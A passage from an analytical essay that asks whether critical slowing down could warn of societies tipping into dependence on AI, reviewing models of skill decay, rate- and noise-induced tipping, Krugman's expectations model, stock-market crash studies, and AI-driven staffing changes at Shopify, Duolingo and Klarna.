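Park and colleagues estimate forgetting rates from four studies, using one number from each. If people lose a fraction of their skill over a time t, the rate is −ln(1 − fraction)/t. This comes to 0.047 per session for students who scored 17 per cent lower after four sessions with GPT-4, and 0.02 per week for endoscopists whose detection of precancerous growths fell by 21 per cent after 12 weeks with AI. The researchers acknowledge that one parameter can always be made to match one number. The losses in the other two studies are partly guesses. For pilots, the researchers treat a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of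 skill, and for users of satellite navigation they infer a 30 per cent loss from a correlation. None of these estimates tests the feedback, because the formula holds delegation constant.

Their main test uses 102 PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries, with the share of the population online as a proxy for delegation. Internet use is a poor proxy because a pupil who is online may be practising algebra, and because the scores end in 2022, before language models came into wide use. A greater problem is that the test takes internet use as given instead of calculating it. It therefore uses only the skill equation, which has a single stable state when delegation is fixed in this way, so even a perfect fit could not show that there are two.

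The model fits well, accounting for 94.6 per cent of the variation with three parameters. Two simpler models fit slightly better but use 16 and 30 parameters. Park and colleagues compare the models by BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. Their model scores 521, against 547 and 541 for the other two. But three parameters shared by all countries cannot explain why Finland scored far above Indonesia at the outset, so each country's curve presumably begins at its own first score. If those 15 starting values are counted as parameters, as the researchers count the starting values in the 16-parameter model, the penalty rises by about 69 and their model comes last.

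The fitted rates also have the odd implication that, in a country where 90 per cent of people are online, mathematical skill would eventually fall below 1 per cent of its maximum, although the decline would take centuries. The model matches a gentle fall over twenty years, but so would several other curves, so the match is little evidence of where the fall ends.

Benchmark scores put every model since 2024 on Park and colleagues' list past the threshold, but the scores are less decisive than they look. One disputed bar exam result determines whether GPT-4 falls just above or just below the simulated threshold. In medicine, GPT-4 reached 1, the highest score the method allows, in March 2023. In the equations, the skilled state loses its stability at that score, which would mean doctors have been sliding into dependence ever since. It is more likely that answering licensing exam questions is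 only a small part of a doctor's work.

Park and colleagues are therefore right to treat the two stable states as a hypothesis, and if anything they trust the decay rates too much.

### Where other models find a second state

Other models of AI dependence from 2026 also have two lasting outcomes, but they get them from different assumptions. The one best suited to a slowing-down warning comes from Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*. Its variable z is adaptive capacity, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring: diagnosing, testing and revising for themselves. With s for the amount of exploration, capacity changes as

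dz/dt = ηs·z^g·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first part of the equation represents rebuilding and the second represents decay. AI that supplies finished answers reduces s. If the exponent g is above 1, rebuilding has increasing returns, so an hour of practice yields more in an office that still has mentors and working routines than in one that has lost them. There are then two stable states even if AI use stays fixed, whereas the skill equation of Park and colleagues has two only if delegation responds to skill.

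In Battu's illustration, g is 2 and AI use runs from 0 to 1. Without AI, capacity rests at 0.95. As AI use grows, the resting point falls until it meets the ridge in a true fold at an AI use of 0.583, where capacity is one half. The recovery rate calculated from the equation drops from 2.9 without AI to 0.67 at an AI use of 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.58. If delegation worked this way, regular tests of adaptive capacity could in principle detect the approaching fold. Even past the fold, capacity recovers by itself if the AI is removed, unless it has already fallen below about 0.05.

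With g at 1 and everything else unchanged, capacity declines smoothly from 0.96 to 0.25 as AI use rises from 0 to 1, and recovers along the same curve as AI use falls. Nobody has measured g for any kind of office work, and Battu presents the numbers as illustrations. The model also allows for AI that makes people explore more, for instance by asking for their diagnosis before showing an answer. More use of this kind of AI would raise capacity.

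In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a skilled and a dependent stable state both exist at every AI skill between 0 and 1, and improving the AI only moves the boundary between them. With the paper's default rate of forgetting, a learner whose skill equals the AI's stays on the skilled side by delegating less than a third of the tasks if both have a skill of 0.5, but less than about 5 per cent if both have a skill of 0.9. An improvement in the AI could therefore leave someone partway through learning on the dependent side, even if their habits haven't changed. The result holds under several changes to the assumptions. For example, if people learn from the AI's answers, the dependent state has a higher level of skill but still exists. The paper illustrates its method with synthetic data.

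*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models shared knowledge rather than individual skill. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. Accurate personal advice from AI reduces their effort, and shared knowledge may then decline until it vanishes. This can happen only if the AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold and human effort responds strongly to that accuracy. In its summary, the MIT Stone Center draws a drastic policy from the model, with a moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge is back above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

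*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, which the collapse depends on, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for using identical cohorts that never overlap, and argues that including older people alongside the young would change the stability results. This might matter in the claims office, where a few assessors near retirement can keep a skill alive through several years when nobody else practises it.

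The nearest thing to a formal model for governments is in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo. Each year an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions is multiplied by 1 − 0.08D, where D is the share of decisions it delegates, with a further 0.09 subtracted if the capacity goes unused. Delegation in turn rises as capacity falls. The paper asserts that the system has two stable outcomes, but it never specifies the function that links delegation to capacity, so no one can check this. The printed equation also rules out a stable state of high capacity, because the multiplier is never above 1 and capacity therefore cannot recover from even a small loss. The paper's supporting figures are also inconsistent. It puts US spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and at about 86 per cent of all federal spending, but total federal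 spending that year was more than $2.5 trillion.

A critic on a discussion forum accepts most of Sahoo's causal chain but doubts that it starts from healthy institutions, because schools, media and government had weakened before AI arrived. If there are two stable states, the objection matters because the starting point can decide which one a country ends up in.

Experiments could test the skill-loss feedback. Battu proposes bringing groups of workers to the same level of AI assistance by different routes, some through a period of much heavier use, and then testing them all on unfamiliar problems without help. The groups should do equally well if only the current level of assistance matters. If they differ, and targeted retraining closes the gap, history matters in the way the model requires. Park and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden drop in skill as AI improves, and for recovery that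 is much slower than the loss once people stop using it. Slow recovery alone would not show that there are two stable states, because a skill with only one can also take longer to regain than to lose. Experiments on separate teams would also reveal little about imitation between firms or the closure of assessors' colleges. Those feedbacks could produce a second stable state even if no individual worker lost any skill.

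## Changes that come without warning: smooth drift, fast forcing and chance

Even if delegation to AI has two stable states, a society can move from one to the other without first showing critical slowing down. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides tipping into three kinds by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the forcing slowly weakens the stable state until it disappears. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks push the system out of a state that is still strongly stable. In rate-induced tipping, the state remains as stable as before but shifts too fast for the system to follow.

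Only bifurcation-induced tipping requires the stable state to weaken, so Ashwin and his co-authors see no reason to expect a useful warning from variance or autocorrelation in the other two cases, with one exception described below. Causes can also combine, as when a shock hits a system that is already lagging behind changing conditions.

Delegation might also involve no tipping at all. Human influence could simply fall a little every year, in a smooth drift with no threshold.

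### A steady decline

Suppose the claims office has only one stable level of skill, which depends on how good the AI is. At first the staff can settle 90 per cent of claims unaided. As the AI improves, the stable level falls by three percentage points a year, reaching 30 per cent after twenty years. Throughout, the office takes four months to recover from a few departures. Once an analyst has subtracted the downward trend, the monthly autocorrelation is 0.78 in both the first year and the twentieth. The variance doesn't change either, as long as the shocks stay the same.

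An analyst who watched only these two statistics would report a healthy office, and would be right that no tipping point was near. The decline shows in the level of skill itself, which a yearly test without the AI would pick up within a few years. (In other smooth declines, such as that of the gently grazed pasture, both statistics do rise.)

Unlike tipping, smooth drift reverses when the forcing reverses. This may not help much with AI, since the forcing would reverse only if AI became worse, more expensive or less available. The permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could therefore happen without a tipping point, through smooth drift that nobody is able or willing to reverse.

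Whether a system appears to have a threshold can depend on what the analyst counts as forcing. If people who have lost influence can no longer get their governments to restrain AI, then AI progress depends partly on that loss and is not a purely external forcing. A system that looked smooth when the analyst took AI progress as given might have a threshold once the analyst includes the politics of AI.

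### Forcing that moves too fast

In rate-induced tipping, the valley slides sideways and the ball trails behind its lowest point, part of the way up the slope. To a first approximation, the ball trails by the valley's speed multiplied by the ball's recovery time. If the valley slides fast enough, the ridge passes under the ball and leaves it outside the valley.

Ashwin and his co-authors work this out for the equation

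dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

where L is the forcing and rises at a constant speed r. At any fixed L, the stable state is x = −L − √m and the ridge is at x = −L + √m. The recovery rate is 2√m whatever the value of L, so holding L still at any point would reveal a perfectly stable system. Now let y = x + L, which amounts to watching the ball from a platform that moves with the valley. Because L grows at speed r,

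dy/dt = y² − (m − r)

This is the fold equation with the sign of its right-hand side reversed and m − r in place of m. A stable state exists only while r is below m, and the recovery rate is 2√(m − r). The table gives results for m = 1, with the autocorrelation calculated between readings one unit of time apart.

| Speed of the forcing (r) | Recovery rate while the forcing moves | Recovery rate with the forcing held still | Lag-1 autocorrelation while it moves |
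|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | no stable state | 2 | none |

In the claims office, y could stand for how far the assessors' knowledge falls short of what they need to check the current AI's work. New versions widen this gap at rate r, while practice and training close it at rate m − y². The closing rate peaks at m when y is zero and falls as the gap grows, because people who are too far behind learn little from the work. If r exceeds m, the assessors fall behind permanently, however well they coped with earlier versions.

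This can happen slowly. Suppose the office has settled at a speed of 0.5 when the speed rises to 1.1. Solving the equation shows that the office then takes about 7.6 units of time to reach the ridge. If its recovery time with the forcing held still is four months, that is just over five years. Managers could save the office at any point before then by holding the software fixed. If the speed rose to 2 instead, they would have about eleven months.

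A test of how quickly the office recovers from small shocks would lead managers to overestimate the speed it can withstand. With a recovery rate of 2 and a ridge 2 units away, the trailing rule gives a speed limit of 4, but the true limit is 1. Ashwin and his co-authors explain that the pull towards the stable state weakens as the system moves away from it. The limit also depends on where the system starts. In their formula, an office that starts with y at 0.8 tips at any speed above 0.36.

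They make an exception to their pessimism about warnings when rate-induced tipping reduces to a fold, as in the second column of the table. They expect similar methods to predict tipping in that case. If the speed of the forcing rose gradually from 0 to 1 over several decades, the recovery rate would fall and the autocorrelation would rise, much as they do before an ordinary fold. But the speed has to change slowly. If it jumps from 0.5 to 1.1 with the release of one new AI model, there is no gradual approach to record.

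### Warnings that arrive late

Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, examined how the statistics behave during a burst of change. They used the same equation with m = 1 but let L rise from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve, fastest in the middle. Because the peak is brief, the peak speed can reach 3 before the system tips, three times the limit for steady movement. They set the peak speed at about 2.8 and added weak noise, and roughly 36 per cent of the simulated systems tipped.

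At the moment of fastest change, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. Ritchie and Sieber found that tipping was most likely about 1.5 units of time after that moment, so both statistics still rose before most of the systems tipped.

For the claims office, 1.5 units is a year. That year would be hard to use, because Ritchie and Sieber calculated the statistics from the whole probability distribution of outcomes, which is like watching a vast number of identical offices at once. One office would produce only twelve monthly readings in that time. Ritchie and Sieber also limit their conclusion to this example, and say it is unclear whether the delay would occur if the forcing rose and fell instead of only rising.

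Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026) are less hopeful in their later paper, *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*. They write that under rapid forcing the standard indicators either fail or give a warning too late to count as early. Such forcing can leave a system far from any of its stable states, and its fluctuations then reveal little about how stable those states are.

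Fast forcing can also prevent tipping. In one of their examples the forcing rises from 0 to 1.7, and their equation implies that the original stable state is missing only while the forcing is between about 0.61 and 1.09. The system tips if the forcing crosses this gap slowly, but if it crosses quickly, the stable state returns before the system has moved far enough to tip. At an intermediate speed, random shocks determine whether it tips. Delegation might have such a gap if AI became good enough to replace trainee assessors before it was good enough to train them. An insurer that passed through this stage in a year would still have its experienced staff, while one that spent fifteen years there might have nobody left to train.

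Fast forcing can delay tipping even where it does not prevent it. According to *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), the delay grows with the rate of change, while noise makes the moment of tipping highly variable. A system may therefore still look normal after the conditions that supported it have gone.

### Two newer methods

Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin replace the slowing-down statistics with a measure of the system's distance from the boundary between states that lead to tipping and states that do not. The boundary moves as the forcing changes. In a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, this distance compared favourably with simpler thresholds as a predictor of tipping. Calculating it requires the system's equations, its present state and the future course of the forcing. Applying it to delegation would therefore require a trustworthy model of society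 and a forecast of AI progress, which together would largely remove the need for a warning statistic.

Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding method in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*. It describes a system's movement as a small number of simple patterns, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at its own rate, and then measures how badly these patterns fit what the system does next. For rate-induced tipping, the description also includes the forcing, and the misfit should grow when the system fails to keep up with its moving stable state. They claim that the method provides a single framework for bifurcation-induced and rate-induced tipping.

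The tests cover four standard model systems, two for each kind of tipping, and a simple model of the Atlantic circulation set up to tip in either way. They also cover five records of real transitions, including a laboratory population of cyanobacteria and the 1996 power blackout in western North America. In the oscillator used for rate-induced tipping, autocorrelation and variance rose whether or not a run tipped, but the new measure rose much more in runs that tipped.

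Their most realistic test used ten runs of a NASA climate model, two of which shifted to a much weaker Atlantic circulation. The misfit rose earlier and more strongly in those two. This is encouraging, but two runs are few, and the researchers used as the forcing a flow of sea ice that an earlier study of the same runs had linked to the weakening. An analyst of delegation would have to choose among AI prices, benchmark scores and many other candidates without such a study as a guide.

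Nathaniel and colleagues also point out that the rise in the simple Atlantic model is hard to interpret without runs that did not tip, and for most real systems such runs don't exist. A country could record a growing misfit between AI progress and its own response without knowing how much misfit is normal.

### Tipping by chance

Noise-induced tipping needs no movement of the valley at all. For weak noise, the average time until random shocks carry a system over the ridge is approximately

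T = C·e^(B/D)

where B is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, D is the strength of the noise (half the variance it adds per unit of time) and C depends on the curvature of the valley and the ridge. For the equation above, with m = 1 and L held still, Ritchie and Sieber give B = 4/3 and C = π.

The exponential makes the wait extremely sensitive to the noise. If D is 1/6, the exponent is 8 and the average wait is about 9,400 units of time. If D doubles to 1/3, the exponent falls to 4 and the average wait to about 170 units, some 55 times shorter, although the recovery rate is still 2.

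With a recovery time of four months, an office would take an average of about 6,200 years to tip without the doubling and 114 years with it. In an industry with a thousand such offices, one would tip about every six years before the doubling, and about nine would tip each year after it. The variance would also double, but the autocorrelation would stay the same, so an analyst who relied on autocorrelation alone would miss the large increase in risk.

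A rise in variance is therefore worth taking seriously even when the autocorrelation is flat, but it can't be used to predict when an office will tip. In this approximation, an office that has survived for fifty years is no closer to tipping than one that opened last week. Ashwin and his co-authors call this kind of tipping intrinsically unpredictable.

Chance can also tip a system before it reaches a fold, because the ridge gets lower as the valley flattens. In the fold equation, the ridge height B is 4/3 times m to the power 1.5. When m falls from 1 to 0.63, B halves, and with D at 1/6 the average wait becomes about 43 times shorter, while the recovery rate falls only from 2 to about 1.6. Most noisy systems would therefore tip long before they slowed dramatically. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse in their simulations to chance of this kind.

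### The argument over Greenland's ice

Climate researchers have argued for years about how to recognise tipping by chance in real data. During the last ice age, the climate over Greenland repeatedly warmed very abruptly, in Dansgaard–Oeschger events. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen searched the ice-core record of these events for signs of slowing. They held that only a rise in both variance and autocorrelation would be sufficient evidence of an approaching fold. According to Ritchie and Sieber, the variance did not increase and the autocorrelation was inconclusive, and Ditlevsen and Johnsen took this as evidence that noise had caused the events.

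*Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) concludes that the onsets of the warm periods were partly noise-induced and spontaneous. In *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011), Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues instead found weak warning signs in ice-core data when they considered the events together, and thought the record best fitted changing external conditions and a bifurcation.

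Greenland's climate made the same kind of jump many times, and specialists who knew when each jump had happened still could not agree on its cause. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to diagnose delegation from a single record. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) also notes that researchers who pick records in which tipping occurred are prone to statistical mistakes.

### When one system tips another

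So far the forcing has come from outside, but it can also come from another system that is itself tipping, and this can turn a slow change into a fast one. In their 2025 study, Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system whose condition drives a second system that moves twenty times faster. They tested how well the trend in the recovery rate could predict tipping within a given time, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

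Predictions for the slow system alone were good at short range but quickly got worse further ahead. Predictions for the fast system kept some value when the slow system's influence on it grew in proportion to the slow system's state, but they were no better than guessing when the slow system influenced it only in the middle of its own transition. In that case, the fast system still tipped through an ordinary fold, but its stability began to weaken only after the slow system's transition had begun.

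Suppose that AI improves over thirty years, that insurers take three of those years to dismiss their assessors, and that a college decides every term whether to keep its course for assessors. Applications to the college hold steady until the dismissals begin, so the course looks secure. Applications then collapse during the dismissals, and the course closes. The college can have at most three years' warning, although AI's improvement took thirty. Someone watching the insurers might have done better, since the slow system in the simulations gave useful warnings at short range.

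This suggests monitoring the earliest system in a chain, but that system may be hard to identify in a society. The losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe reinforce one another, whereas influence in the simulations runs in only one direction. Ashwin and colleagues leave the two-way case to later work.

### Whether AI progress is slow forcing

Slowing-down warnings work only when forcing is slow. Ashwin, Wieczorek and their co-authors caution that there is no general reason to assume that it is. Current measurements suggest that AI is unlikely to meet this condition.

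METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to measurements published in 2026, this length doubles about every four months. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, a range the strongest models have now reached. In March 2026 it also corrected its estimates for some recent models, lowering them by up to a fifth. The table therefore also includes a doubling time twice as long, and compares both with the time that various responses take.

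| Response | Time taken | Growth in task length if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented claims office recovers from three departures | 4 months | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| A firm works through a yearly budget | 12 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| An analyst collects twenty monthly readings | 20 months | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |
| A student completes a three-year degree | 36 months | 512-fold | 23-fold |
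| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal to entry into force | about 40 months | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |

The analyst's row is the most damaging for the method. Twenty readings are very few for estimating an autocorrelation, and the estimate makes sense only if conditions stay roughly constant while the analyst collects the readings. Neither a 32-fold change nor a 5.7-fold one is close to constant.

However, task length may exaggerate the push on society, because tipping depends on how fast the stable state moves. If each doubling in task length moves that state by the same amount, exponential progress moves it at a steady rate, which is the case in which a slow approach to the limit could still be visible. If each doubling lowered the level at which unaided skill would settle by three percentage points, the trailing rule would put a claims office with a recovery time of four months about three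 points behind, and a college that needs three years to adjust 27 points behind. Rate-induced tipping would then be a greater danger for schools and legislatures than for firms, and these slower institutions also leave the fewest readings per recovery.

### Why adoption may be slower

The best reply is that a claims office responds to the AI it uses, and adoption may be far slower than the growth in capability. An insurer has to sign contracts, connect old databases, satisfy its regulator and decide who pays when the AI gets a claim wrong. The share of firms that use AI also cannot keep doubling every four months, because a share of 20 per cent reaches 80 per cent after two doublings and cannot double again. If delegation across a country takes twenty years, the forcing would be slow for an office or a local labour market that recovers in a few months.

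This reply is persuasive for national averages but much weaker for individual firms. A country's adoption curve can be smooth even though each insurer switches over a weekend, because different insurers switch in different years. For the assessors in one office, the forcing is a single large step. Capability also keeps growing while firms hesitate, so late adopters start with a much stronger system than early ones did. If a change in the law or a drop in price removed whatever was holding firms back, adoption could speed up sharply, even if AI progress had slowed by then.

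Delegation could therefore erode skill differently in a firm than in a country. In a single firm, a sudden change of software or the chance departure of several employees seems a more likely cause of lost skill than a slow approach to a fold. In a whole country, slow adoption makes such an approach possible, but smooth drift could also explain the decline without assuming a second stable state.

A long halt in both AI progress and adoption would help distinguish some of these cases. If the trouble were rate-induced, institutions that had not yet crossed the ridge would catch up and regain some skill. If the drift were smooth, skill would settle close to its current level. A society near a fold would stay there and still recover slowly from shocks. A society at risk from chance would remain in equal danger until someone reduced the shocks.

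## Why people who look ahead can skip the slowing down

A halt in AI progress would stabilize delegation only if insurers responded solely to the AI they can buy today. Real managers also respond to what they expect their rivals to do, so they may dismiss their assessors before the AI has changed.

### What can jump and what cannot

Skill has to change gradually, because nobody can train twenty assessors in a week. The numbers of experienced staff and signed contracts also change slowly, but a share price, a hiring plan or a belief about the rest of the industry can change in an afternoon.

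Slowing-down statistics measure how a quantity drifts back after a push, so they suit quantities that change slowly. A plan changes as soon as the beliefs behind it change, with no gradual return to measure. Gianluca Grimalda, refereeing a study of used electric cars, made the related point that expectations can push a social system all at once. Delegation involves both slow quantities and plans, since a board can change its plan in one meeting and the staff then lose their skills over several years.

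### When beliefs choose the outcome

If an industry has two stable states, either its past or people's expectations might determine which one it ends up in. In *History vs. Expectations* (1989; journal version 1991), Krugman worked out when each one does. In his model, workers choose between two industries, one of which becomes more productive as it grows. We can replace the workers with insurers choosing between assessors and AI.

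Let x be the share of the industry's claims that go to AI. Giving a claim to AI instead of a person brings a gain of β(x − x*), where β is the strength of the increasing returns and x* is the break-even share, below which the gain is negative. If insurers looked only at today's gain, x would rise whenever it was above x* and fall whenever it was below. The break-even share would then be the ridge, and the industry's past alone would determine which way x moved.

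Krugman objects that this story is inconsistent. If firms move only gradually, moving must be costly, and a firm that pays to move will care about the gains in later years. Those gains depend on what other firms will do, which depends on what they expect in turn. He therefore adds a second variable, q, the present value of all future gains from having one more unit of work done by AI. The cost of moving rises with the square of the speed, and firms speed up until the cost of going slightly faster equals q. This gives

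dx/dt = γq

dq/dt = rq − β(x − x*)

Here γ is high when moving is cheap, and r is the interest rate at which firms discount the future. In the second equation, today's gain plus any rise in q must equal the interest on q.

The share x has to start from where it is, but q can jump, because it reflects only beliefs about the future. Whether more than one belief can be correct depends on the growth rates of the system,

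ρ = [r ± √(r² − 4βγ)]/2

If r² is greater than 4βγ, only one path is consistent from each starting share, and it leads to the end that is profitable today. If r² is smaller, the square root is imaginary and the paths spiral outwards from x*. The industry can then reach either end from any share in a range around x*, which Krugman calls the overlap, if everyone expects it to reach that end.

Beliefs lose this power when firms discount the future heavily, because firms then care little about what others will do later. Beliefs also lose it when increasing returns are weak, because other firms' choices then hardly matter, and when adjustment is slow, because today's gains will last for years whatever anyone believes.

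The table uses the values β = 1, r = 0.1 and x* = 0.5 from Krugman's example. The second column gives the fastest possible move to AI, and the last column comes from solving his equations.

| Ease of moving (γ) | Fastest move, in percentage points of claims a year | 4βγ, to compare with r² = 0.01 | Starting shares from which beliefs decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.008 | none |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.04 | 35% to 65% |
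| 0.02 | 10 | 0.08 | 16% to 84% |
| 0.04 | 20 | 0.16 | all |

In the last row, suppose that no insurer delegates at first, and then a few try AI on 2 per cent of the industry's claims. While everyone expects the industry to stay with people, the experiment disappears in about five weeks. It would disappear just as fast the week before beliefs changed, so recovery from small disturbances does not slow beforehand. When beliefs do change, q jumps from −5 to about 2.1 and claims begin moving to AI at once. For almost four years, every delegated claim loses money. After about six and a half years, AI handles all claims, although it has not improved during this time.

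Krugman also describes a stranger possibility, in which everyone expects a rush to begin at some unknown date. Some insurers would then keep an unprofitable AI system to be in place when the rush comes. The share of claims that goes to AI would stay constant until it started to climb on a random day. Krugman thinks most stories of this sort are fairly silly, but he finds nothing in the model that rules them out.

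This calculation assumes that all firms are identical. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann argue in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy* that models of identical people exaggerate the importance of self-fulfilling beliefs, because differences between people can stabilise the outcome. Insurers differ a great deal, so the ranges in the table are probably too wide.

### How small shocks restore a threshold

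Kiminori Matsuyama, whom Krugman credits with first noticing the spirals, published a more general model of industrialization in 1991. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) simplified it. In the simplified version, people can switch industries only when a chance arrives at random, much as insurers can switch when a software contract comes up for renewal. If outside conditions never change, beliefs again decide the outcome over some range of those conditions. The range shrinks as people become more impatient relative to the time between chances.

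Frankel and Pauzner then let one outside condition vary randomly, and the multiple outcomes disappeared. In their example, factories use oil and workshops do not, and at $1,000 a barrel everyone would choose a workshop regardless of what others did. At $999, a worker knows that the price may soon reach $1,000 and send others to the workshops, so she chooses a workshop too. At $998, workers know what others would do at $999, and the same reasoning applies. Similar reasoning works upwards from a price so low that everyone would choose a factory. The downward reasoning stops at $50 and the upward reasoning at $10. Between those prices, the choice depends on how many people already work in each industry, and beliefs have no independent role.

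The result holds for very small shocks. It requires that extreme conditions could make either choice best regardless of what others do, that the condition changes often, and that its present value helps predict its future value. The price and quality of AI plausibly meet all three requirements.

Insurers who reason this way would switch early. Suppose AI's advantage is z for an insurer that delegates alone, and z + x when a share x of the industry delegates. Short-sighted insurers starting from no delegation would adopt AI when z reached 0, and would abandon it only if z later fell to −1. If they instead look ahead, discount at 10 per cent a year and get a chance to switch every two years on average, Frankel and Pauzner's formula for small shocks gives adoption at a z of about −0.45 and abandonment at about −0.55. The industry would adopt AI while it was still clearly worse for any insurer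 that adopted it alone, and long before a short-sighted industry would have tipped.

Recovery also would not slow on the way to this threshold. Below it, every insurer that gets the chance goes back to assessors, so a small amount of stray delegation fades with a recovery time of two years, whether z is −2 or −0.46. The recovery time stays the same because identical insurers all change their minds at the same point. In Brock and Durlauf's model, where people differ, recovery does slow before a jump, so slowing could return in an industry with enough variety among insurers.

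If Frankel and Pauzner are right about delegation, an analyst should track the advantage of AI and compare it with the threshold. But calculating the threshold requires the insurers' payoffs, which nobody has measured. The insurers would also have to make complicated calculations, trust one another to do the same, and agree on how conditions are likely to change. Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge these demands. Managers who disagree about whether AI will take over claims in two years or in twenty do not meet the last one. It is also unclear whether the result holds when firms can move at any time but pay more for moving quickly, as in Krugman's model.

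### Preferences that people hide

A record can also fail to show an approaching change because people conceal what they think. Kuran (1989) used this to explain why revolutions surprise even those who take part in them. In his model, people have a private opinion of the government and a public one. A government that most people hate can keep wide public support because nobody wants to be first to object. A minor shock may then lead a few people to object openly, which makes it safer for others to join them. In a conversation in the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalled that weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution.

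The public record might reveal very little before a sudden change. In Granovetter's altered crowd, only one person would riot until a single person became slightly bolder, and then all hundred would. A daily count of rioters before that would have stayed at one, so its variance would not have risen.

People may also hide their opinions about delegation. Assessors could tell their manager that they still check the AI's decisions when most of them stopped months ago. A manager could praise the staff in public while waiting for another firm to replace its staff first. If a survey weren't anonymous, it might record stable support for human judgement until the week that support collapsed. Anonymous surveys and tests without the AI would help show what the assessors are doing, but a skill test wouldn't reveal the manager's plans.

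### What stock market crashes show

Share prices depend heavily on expectations, and there are long records of them. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They subtracted a smooth curve from the daily closing values and calculated the statistics in a moving window of 500 days. They then measured the trend in each statistic over the 250 days before each crash using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (a consistent fall) to 1 (a consistent rise).

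Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, while autocorrelation had a weak trend or none. The German DAX, the British FTSE and two other American indices gave broadly similar results for the later crashes, although the evidence for rising variance in the two American indices was weaker in 1987 and 2008.

Variance had a mixed record as a warning of crashes. In 115 years of data for the Dow, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which variance had a very strong upward trend (a tau above 0.9). Five came before the four major crashes and four before smaller crises. The other seven were false alarms. Even this count is generous, because one of the signals counted as a success ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash. Another, counted as a warning of the crash of 2000, began in 1995, and an investor who sold then would have missed most of the boom.

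Guttal and colleagues conclude that random shocks cause crashes, and that the crashes do not occur near a tipping point. Their simple model reproduces the pattern when the shocks gradually grow stronger.

The flat autocorrelation has a simpler explanation. A share price behaves much like a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the last and nothing pulls the price back. After an analyst subtracts a smooth curve from a random walk, the autocorrelation of what remains depends on how much the analyst smoothed, while the variance still depends on the size of the daily changes. One would therefore expect rising variance with flat autocorrelation in any market that became more turbulent, whether or not it had a stable state to lose.

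Traders also have a reason to speed up slow price recoveries. If they could see that a share took months to return to its usual level after a shock, they could buy it early and profit, and their buying would push the price back up sooner. Nobody can speed up the recovery of a claims office's skill by trading on it. The crash studies are therefore good evidence about quantities that can jump, but weak evidence about staff and skills.

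The findings also conflict. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, tested for slowing before Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. They found statistical evidence of slowing before Black Monday, where Guttal and colleagues found none, but their results for the three later crises were mixed or insignificant. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* still treats crashes as critical transitions, but looks for warnings in the changing structure of financial networks. On present evidence, slowing in prices is not a dependable sign of a crash.

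### Company plans that changed overnight

Companies can change their plans for delegation quickly. In a memo published in April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked for more staff. He also made using AI a basic expectation of every employee. The hiring rule changed in a day, but the existing workforce stayed the same, so the effect on what people can do without AI would appear only gradually.

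Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and that it would not wait for the technology to become perfect. This is close to the behaviour in Krugman's model, since the firm was acting on the AI it expected to have. In May, after public criticism, von Ahn wrote that Duolingo was still hiring employees at the same speed as before. The company's stated plans had therefore changed much more than its staff numbers.

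Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink from about 4,500 to about 3,500, mostly by not replacing people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna could still reverse its plan, perhaps because it could hire many people whom other companies had trained. If the whole industry had made the same choice ten years earlier, there might have been nobody to recruit.

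None of these cases establishes that a company delegated because it expected its rivals to. Better evidence would be a group of firms that changed their plans soon after a competitor's announcement, while the AI available to them stayed the same.

### The slow quantities underneath

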